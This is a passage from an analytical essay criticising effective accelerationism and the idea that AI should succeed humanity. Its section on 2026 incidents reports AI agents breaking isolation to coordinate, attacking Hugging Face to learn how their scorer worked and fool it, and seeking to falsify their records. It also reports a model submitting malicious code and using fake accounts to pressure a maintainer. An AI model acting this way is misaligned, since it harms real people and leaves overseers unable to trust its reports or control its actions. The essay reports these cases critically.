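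This partly supports their argument for variety, but selection also reduces variety. After 20 generations the fitter type makes up more than 97% of the population, so almost no variety is left. Unless something keeps producing new types, free competition ends in the uniformity they warn against.

Fitness in this calculation is only a count of descendants, so the result is the same whether the fitter type is a wiser species or a more contagious virus. The calculation also depends on each type's fitness staying fixed, which fails if one type spreads by harming the rest. For example, a company that gained customers by dropping its safety tests might force its rivals to do the same, and all of them could end up worse off.

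Evolution also does not rank all living things on one scale. Perunov and colleagues point out that blue whales and phytoplankton flourish in the same ocean and depend on each other, so it is meaningless to ask which is fitter. Intelligence is one of many ways to survive, and bacteria have done very well without it.

Nothing in Fisher's theorem supports the claim in the 2022 *Notes* that conscious minds would outcompete unfeeling ones. A trait could make a successor valuable without helping it spread.

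Verdon's comparison of AI systems with dogs is a better reply. As long as people decide which systems to keep, selection could well favour AI that is good for humans. But dogs turned out friendly because people controlled which ones bred, so the comparison is an argument for keeping human control over which AI systems survive. The comparison no longer holds if AI systems choose their own successors, or if people can no longer switch them off.

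### From "is" to "ought"

Even if physics and evolution did favour a future run by machines, it would not follow that people should help to bring it about. David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality move from what *is* the case to what *ought* to be without explaining the step.

A reader made a similar objection in a comment under the *Notes*. In the reader's example, your mother has cancer, and her doctor could treat her but says it would be wrong to, because it is the "will of the universe" that she should die so that the nutrients in her body can feed younger living things. He then explains how nitrogen returns to the soil. Everything he says about nitrogen may be true, but it is no reason to let her die.

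Another reader replied that e/acc doesn't ask people to accept whatever happens. This reader described life as matter that captures free energy to preserve itself, and argued that whatever expands life is good and that humans seem to have the best chance of carrying it to other planets. This position is stronger than the doctor's because it openly adds a value to the physics, but people then have to defend that value. It also implies that the mother's treatment should depend on how much she could still contribute to the spread of life, whereas most people think she should have it because she is ill and wants to live.

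Energy is a doubtful measure of what is good for living things. England remarked to Carroll that he couldn't replace a sandwich with the same amount of energy in gamma radiation or TNT. Most ways of putting energy into an organism damage it, so it needs energy in one of the few forms that keep it intact.

In *Torah and the Thermodynamics of Life*, in the Jewish Review of Books, England also warned against turning science into a "full-blown belief system" with a mystical side. He was talking about people who believe that the universe is fundamentally mathematical and didn't mention e/acc, but his reason applies to it too. He regards the laws of physics as models that people make of what is predictable, and people can't work out what to want from such a model.

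Verdon's slogan "accelerate or die" avoids Hume's objection because it appeals to survival, which nearly everyone already wants. If only those who grow survive, people have a reason to grow. But the argument then depends on whether building superintelligence quickly and leaving it free would help people survive or kill them, as AI safety researchers think it might, and thermodynamics can't settle that question.

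Campaigning for something inevitable is also odd. No one needs to help if the universe will produce larger and smarter civilisations anyway, and if it won't, people have a real choice and need a reason to choose one way or the other. Verdon can answer that the bias is only statistical and that human effort is one of the ways it operates. He can add that delay wastes energy, since stars burn whether or not anyone uses their light.

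But a delay would matter little on the timescales that interest Verdon. A civilisation that could last a billion years would lose a millionth of that time by waiting a thousand years. The wait would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of losing the whole future by more than one in a million. Another commenter under the *Notes* made a similar argument, and the reply was that some other disaster might destroy civilisation while it waited. That is a fair point, but to weigh that risk against the danger from AI, accelerationists would have to estimate the danger from AI, which Verdon declines to do.

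### Whether anyone can steer

Effective accelerationists also argue, more practically, that people couldn't steer AI even if they had good reason to. They say that rivals overtake anyone who slows down and that no planner knows enough to choose the right direction.

Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI safety company Conjecture, challenged Verdon on this in a debate on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk in early 2024. They discussed whether any technology should be banned, using leaded petrol as one example. Refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and the market spread it around the world. Governments then removed it country by country, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. To do this, regulators needed to know that lead poisons people and that engines could run without it, but they didn't need a model of the whole economy.

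An accelerationist could reply that governments acted on leaded petrol only after decades of visible harm, whereas AI safety advocates want limits on dangers nobody has seen yet. Regulators acting that early are more likely to be wrong. But waiting for visible harm makes sense only if people can recover from it, and they might not be able to recover from harm caused by superintelligence.

Leahy and Verdon also debated whether the F-16 fighter jet's designs should be open source. This is a hard case for Verdon's view that power stays balanced when everyone has similar capabilities, because if a technology makes attack easier than defence, giving it to everyone can leave everyone less safe.

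Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, built his alternative to e/acc around that distinction. He introduced it as d/acc in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), with the "d" standing mainly for defence and decentralisation. He wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as vaccines, air filtering and more secure software. He shares Verdon's fear of concentrated power and prefers defences that don't require everyone to trust a central authority. But he doesn't think the market will develop them quickly enough on its own.

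In a second essay, in January 2025, Buterin made proposals that went further than Verdon would accept. He proposed making people legally liable for harm done by AI and, if that wasn't enough, being ready to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. AI chips would need regular permission from several international bodies to keep running.

The two men debated in early 2026 on a podcast run by a16z, Andreessen's venture capital firm. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* presents the choice as between pushing progress as quickly as possible and accelerating more carefully to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. They discussed topics including thermodynamics, open hardware and whether to slow AI down. The firm reposted the episode that April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), describing its subject as whether AI progress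 "can or should be steered".

Those are separate questions, and Verdon's own proposals suggest that the answer to the first is yes. He campaigns for open-source AI and a right to own computing power, both meant to change who controls the technology. Even in calling for acceleration, he assumes that people can affect the pace. His real disagreement with Buterin is over how much to steer AI and whom to trust to steer it.

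Buterin's approach has a weakness too, because AI is hard to sort into defence and attack. A model that finds flaws in software is useful both for fixing them and for exploiting them. Better vaccines and safer software would also do little to stop a superintelligence that found another way to achieve its goals. That is probably why he wants to keep the option of a pause, although a pause would need the kind of international control that Verdon fears most.

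## Whether preferring humans is a prejudice, and whether AI successors would be worth having

Page's charge of speciesism does not depend on thermodynamics or any forecast about AI, so it needs a separate answer. The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, in a leaflet against animal experiments. The philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), where he compared speciesism to racism and sexism.

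Singer says that equal interests deserve equal weight, so a given amount of pain is as bad in a pig as in a person. This doesn't mean that animals should get the same treatment as people, since a pig has no use for a vote. He also says that only beings that can suffer or enjoy things have interests, so kicking a stone does it no wrong.

A thought experiment by the philosopher David Chalmers helps extend this to silicon. Suppose surgeons replaced the neurons in your brain one at a time with chips that did exactly the same job. You would go on talking and acting as before, and it would be very strange if your experience faded while you sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. If you would still be conscious at the end, then a silicon mind can feel as much as a biological one, and being made of silicon is no reason to care about it less.

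Leading AI safety advocates accept this. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to spread fear of superintelligence, wrote in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. They disagree with Page about what follows from this principle.

The principle applies only to minds that can feel. Chalmers's example is a working copy of a human brain, and today's AI systems work quite differently. If Page's reported "red herring" remark meant that consciousness doesn't matter at all, he could not use Singer's reason for calling anyone a speciesist, because a mind that feels nothing has no interests to neglect.

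### From equal standing to replacement

Singer's principle also counts human interests, and about eight billion people have an interest in staying alive. Anyone who wants AI to replace them must therefore also argue, for example, that digital minds would be worth more than humans, or so numerous that their happiness would outweigh the loss.

Some people do make such claims. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium in New York in September 2025 about building a "worthy successor" to humanity. Its organiser, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He asked whether we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could carry it much further and experience kinds of bliss that humans can't imagine.

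The image makes replacement look harmless because a torch, unlike a person who dies and loses everything, loses nothing when it burns out. Samuel's own reply is that value is always value *to* someone, and humans are valuable to themselves. That won't persuade people who think the best future is the one with the most happiness, but they then have to defend killing people to bring it about.

The journalist David A. Price calls people untroubled by such a future "cheerful apocalyptics", as Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. Price interviewed Richard Sutton, the pioneer of reinforcement learning, for a Wall Street Journal essay that Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes at length. Sutton compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Price asked if he would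 be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton answered that there was nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species eventually go extinct. He thought that if people really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "it would be OK".

Parents don't need such a button because no child can overpower everyone else, and because children inherit most of human nature. Parents also work hard to give their children decent values, which is much closer to alignment than to leaving them alone.

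The same point weakens Page's reported objection to enslaving digital minds. Enslaving someone means overriding their wishes, and an AI has no wishes before training. Training will give it some goals whether or not its developers choose them carefully, so choosing them well need not override any wish the AI already has. The word "enslave" would be fairer if people forced a conscious AI to act against its existing wishes.

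People may also favour their own kind without despising others. A father who feeds his own child first need not think other children matter less. In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), the philosopher Bernard Williams defended a similar loyalty to humanity. He imagined wise and fair-minded aliens whose plans required humans to give way, and thought the right question for a human who supported them was "Which side are you on?"

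Racists have also appealed to loyalty, so loyalty must have limits. It allows a father to feed his own child before the neighbour's, but not to poison the neighbour's child. Similarly, loyalty to humans could justify refusing to build a rival or give it power, but not tormenting a digital mind that can suffer. Refusing to build such a mind wrongs nobody, because it does not yet exist.

The people AI would displace have also had no say. Jaron Lanier, the virtual reality pioneer, told Price that the few people who think humans should get out of AI's way hold positions of great influence. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* includes the complaint that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked the public whether it wanted their chatbots. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, recounts a conversation with someone at a large AI lab who expected a superintelligence, hopefully a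 kind one, to rule everyone permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he spoke as if someone else had already decided it.

Ginevra Davis offers a kinder picture in Arena Magazine, comparing humanity's role as a "bootloader" to that of the immigrants who came through Ellis Island. But those immigrants chose to come, and their children did not need them to die.

It is hard to see why a handful of engineers should decide for everyone else whether AI replaces humans, though a vote wouldn't settle everything, since conscious AIs would have a stake too. An accelerationist could reply that nobody voted on the steam engine either, but most people who disliked steam engines survived them, and people who object to AI successors might not.

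### Alexander's test for a successor

The blogger Scott Alexander accepts that a non-human future could be good. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), he answers Page and the effective accelerationists by name and asks what sort of AI would make handing over the future bearable.

Alexander starts with two stories. In the optimistic one, AIs resemble cleverer humans with recognisable hopes and dreams. They live beside people for a while, some humans merge with them, and together they settle the galaxy, while ordinary humans stay on Earth or die out. The settlers remember their ancestors fondly and make art that humans might not understand. In the pessimistic story, a paperclip maximiser, a stock example in AI safety of a very capable system with a trivial goal, kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Alexander imagines it feeling nothing and making no art. He expects something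 in between, which he could call "catastrophic" or "basically fine" depending on the details.

Alexander lists consciousness first because losing it permanently might mean losing everything of value. If any mind clever enough to outcompete humans would also be conscious, there is little to worry about. But perhaps only a few ways of processing information produce experience. He notes that human consciousness seems closely tied to brain waves, and that existing AIs have nothing like them. This is weak evidence, since brain waves might be a side effect of how neurons work, but no one has a reliable test for consciousness in a machine.

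He would also want successors to be distinct individuals. Millions of copies of a model already run separately, but he isn't sure a large group of them working together would be more like a nation than a hive mind.

The remaining traits are curiosity, science, philosophy and art. Some science would survive in almost any successor, because even a paperclip maximiser needs physics. Art is less likely to survive. If humans make it mostly to show off to one another, minds with a different sense of self might not make any. Music may also be an accident of how the human brain developed. Intense training for a single goal could remove all of these traits.

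Verdon offers merging with AI as one of humanity's ways forward. Alexander doesn't expect this to happen by default, and he is more confident about this than about his other points. People have never merged with swords, cars or laptops, even where surgeons could have managed it. A calculator implanted in the brain would be little better than a handheld one, and a real merger would rewire so much of the brain that the result might no longer be the same person. In chess, teams of grandmasters and computers could beat computers alone for about ten years after Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander argues that by the time anyone can merge with AI, doing so will probably no longer help.

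Chess is a narrow case because a human partner contributes only moves. In politics or medicine, a human might still contribute the authority to decide. But chess does give us a reason to doubt that competition will keep humans in partnerships with AI.

Alexander then supposes that the successors have every trait he wants. He imagines a fleet of conscious, cultured aliens coming to Earth to kill everyone and take the planet's resources, and asks whether people should stop the fleet if they found a way. He bets that even Page would side with the humans. Calling that speciesism, he says, would be like calling Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He argues that rights to life, liberty and property come before any comparison of how advanced the two sides are, and that aliens willing to violate those rights are less superior than they think.

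He would be most willing to accept an AI successor that did not want to replace humans by force. But he doesn't expect such an AI to appear by default, and he thinks making a successor worth being proud of takes the same work as making an AI that people can trust with humanity's fate. If he is right, people who hope for worthy successors need alignment research as much as everyone else does.

### Why humane values might not arise by themselves

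Alexander says little about why the default would be bad. Yudkowsky had given much of the reasoning in *Value Is Fragile* (2009), where he argued that human values have many parts and that losing just one could ruin the future. For example, a mind with every human value except a sense of boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it forever.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explain in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) why training may fail to instil such values. Evolution favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, yet it produced people who enjoy calorie-free sweeteners, because sweetness was a reliable sign of energy only in the environment where those ancestors lived. Developers likewise reward an AI for how it behaves in training, where many different motives could produce the same good behaviour. Those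 motives may lead to different behaviour once the AI has new options, and few of them amount to caring about people.

Yudkowsky may exaggerate how closely a successor's values have to match ours. Human cultures value very different things, and most contain lives worth living. A successor could be odd by human standards and still have friendships, projects and joy. But someone still has to explain why training would produce those things rather than a drive towards something empty.

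Modern AI offers one possible explanation, since language models learn from vast amounts of human writing. At Faggella's symposium, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that he was fine with humans not surviving because their text had trained the AIs, so the human spirit would live on in them. A commenter on *Alignment and Succession* gives the example of replacing every human with a copy of Claude 3 Opus, one of Anthropic's older models. This avoids part of Yudkowsky's worry, because people already know what Claude 3 Opus is like.

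But Anthropic trained that model to have a good character, so its good qualities are no evidence of how a model would turn out if nobody tried to make it good. A model can also learn from books what kindness is without becoming kind, just as a con artist can understand honesty without being honest.

### What AI agents did in 2026

An incident in July 2026 bears on Page's reported confidence that free digital minds would almost certainly turn out well. OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. The attack was mainly meant to reveal how the test's automatic scorer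 worked so that the agents could fool it. They recognised that the attack was outside their tasks but joined anyway, and they also looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done.

Alexander had wondered whether copies of a model would behave like a nation or a hive mind, and these agents behaved a little like both. They had names, divided up the work and negotiated, but some also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Their cooperation made the misconduct more effective, even though cooperation is often a virtue.

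METR, which independently evaluates AI models, warns that it had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. One investigator, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, still called the incident "a major warning shot".

The other incident happened while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The institute reports no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The testers had given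 the model internet access and switched off the cyberattack safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general releases.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were only part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly. Evidently a model can recognise a harm and cause it anyway. The argument from human writing does not account for this gap between understanding values and acting on them.

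These incidents make "almost certain" hard to defend as a description of what happens when capable systems escape their limits. A supporter of Page could answer that the agents weren't free in his sense, because humans had trained them to pursue scores. That may well be why they misbehaved. But any AI gets its goals from some process, and nobody has described one that would make an AI good without influencing its values.

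The incidents are much weaker evidence about superintelligence. The agents were working on tasks people had set, in unusual conditions, and showed no plan to rule anyone. A superintelligence might be trained differently, understand the consequences of its actions far better, and be much better at hiding its goals. Good behaviour by today's models would be equally poor evidence, because a system that people can still switch off has reasons to behave well that it would lose if they could no longer switch it off.

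### Three reasons to let AI's values prevail

A person might want AI's values to prevail because AI would discover moral truth, because selection favours those values, or because what a mind is made of should not matter. People often treat these reasons as one, but each needs its own defence.

The appeal to moral truth starts from the idea that a superintelligence would understand ethics better than humans do, just as it would understand physics better. Samuel reports that successionists, who think AI should take over as humanity's rightful heir, believe AIs could become our moral superiors. The argument works only if there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants, a sufficiently intelligent mind could find them, and finding them would make it act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims, and the behaviour of Mythos 5 is a small reason to doubt the last.

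Even if all three hold, people wouldn't need to give up control, because an AI could explain what it had discovered and let them decide. A successionist might object that slave owners would have ignored such advice, and that people might ignore the AI too. That is a fair worry, but people would still need some way to tell a moral discovery from a mistake or an excuse, and deferring to the AI whose judgement is in question wouldn't give them one.

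The argument that a mind's moral worth doesn't depend on what it is made of is sound, but it shows only that conscious digital minds would matter, not that their values should override everyone else's. The argument that whichever minds win a competition should prevail is weaker, because winning shows only that they are good at competing.

Page's reported case relies mainly on the claim about material. He also seems to have appealed to selection, since he spoke of cosmic evolution and, in the *New York Times* account, of a competition that the best kinds of intelligence would win. Effective accelerationists rely mainly on selection, and because they have no allegiance to biology, they have one less reason to resist the result. Neither Page, as far as the accounts show, nor the founders of e/acc argue that AI would discover moral truth. Verdon could hardly argue that while holding that suffering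 isn't objective from the standpoint of physics. But of the three arguments, only the one from moral truth would give people a reason to defer to AI because its values were *better*.

### The critics' quarrel over "successionism"

Critics of these views disagree about how many people hold them. Samuel and the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström have both written about AI successionism as a distinct position. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* also treats it as a distinct ideology, and predicts that it will spread because it lets people who dread what AI may do tell themselves that their replacement is desirable, heroic or inevitable. This may explain the view's appeal, but it doesn't show that the view is false.

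In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley, argues that the label misleads because many people who reject successionism also want posthumans to replace our species. They want the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves, with uploaded or enhanced minds, rather than separate AIs. On this view, many safety advocates disagree with successionists only about who should replace our species, and they want alignment so that they can join the superintelligence.

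Torres cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who has said that people must merge with machines to survive, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has written that digital human minds might someday help humanity go beyond its physical limits. Torres also cites Yudkowsky, who once wondered aloud whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around.

Uploading might not preserve the people who choose it. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, points out that anyone could copy an uploaded mind. If one copy were in France and the other in China, you would have to be in both places at once, which Torres considers incoherent. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, whom Torres quotes, calls uploading a technologically sophisticated form of suicide. If they are right, today's people would not survive in a future of uploads any more than in a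 future of separate AIs.

Torres recognises that someone can want posthumans to exist without wanting ordinary humans to disappear, and calls this the coexistence view. But Torres thinks coexistence is totally implausible, because ordinary humans would be useless to posthumans and would take up resources.

That is a prediction about what posthumans would do, and Torres uses it to group together people with very different aims. Torres admits that Amodei would probably never say in public that humans should die out. People already protect many species that are of no use to them, and an aligned superintelligence could in principle protect humans who chose to stay as they are. It also matters a great deal morally whether a species ends because its members chose to change or because something killed them.

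Samuel's reporting gives Torres some support, though. Not everyone at the New York symposium accepted the successionist label, and some hoped to keep a version of humanity going. One biologist wanted to merge humans with AI and then let the AI control both its own evolution and ours. He told the group that only a select few people would make it through.
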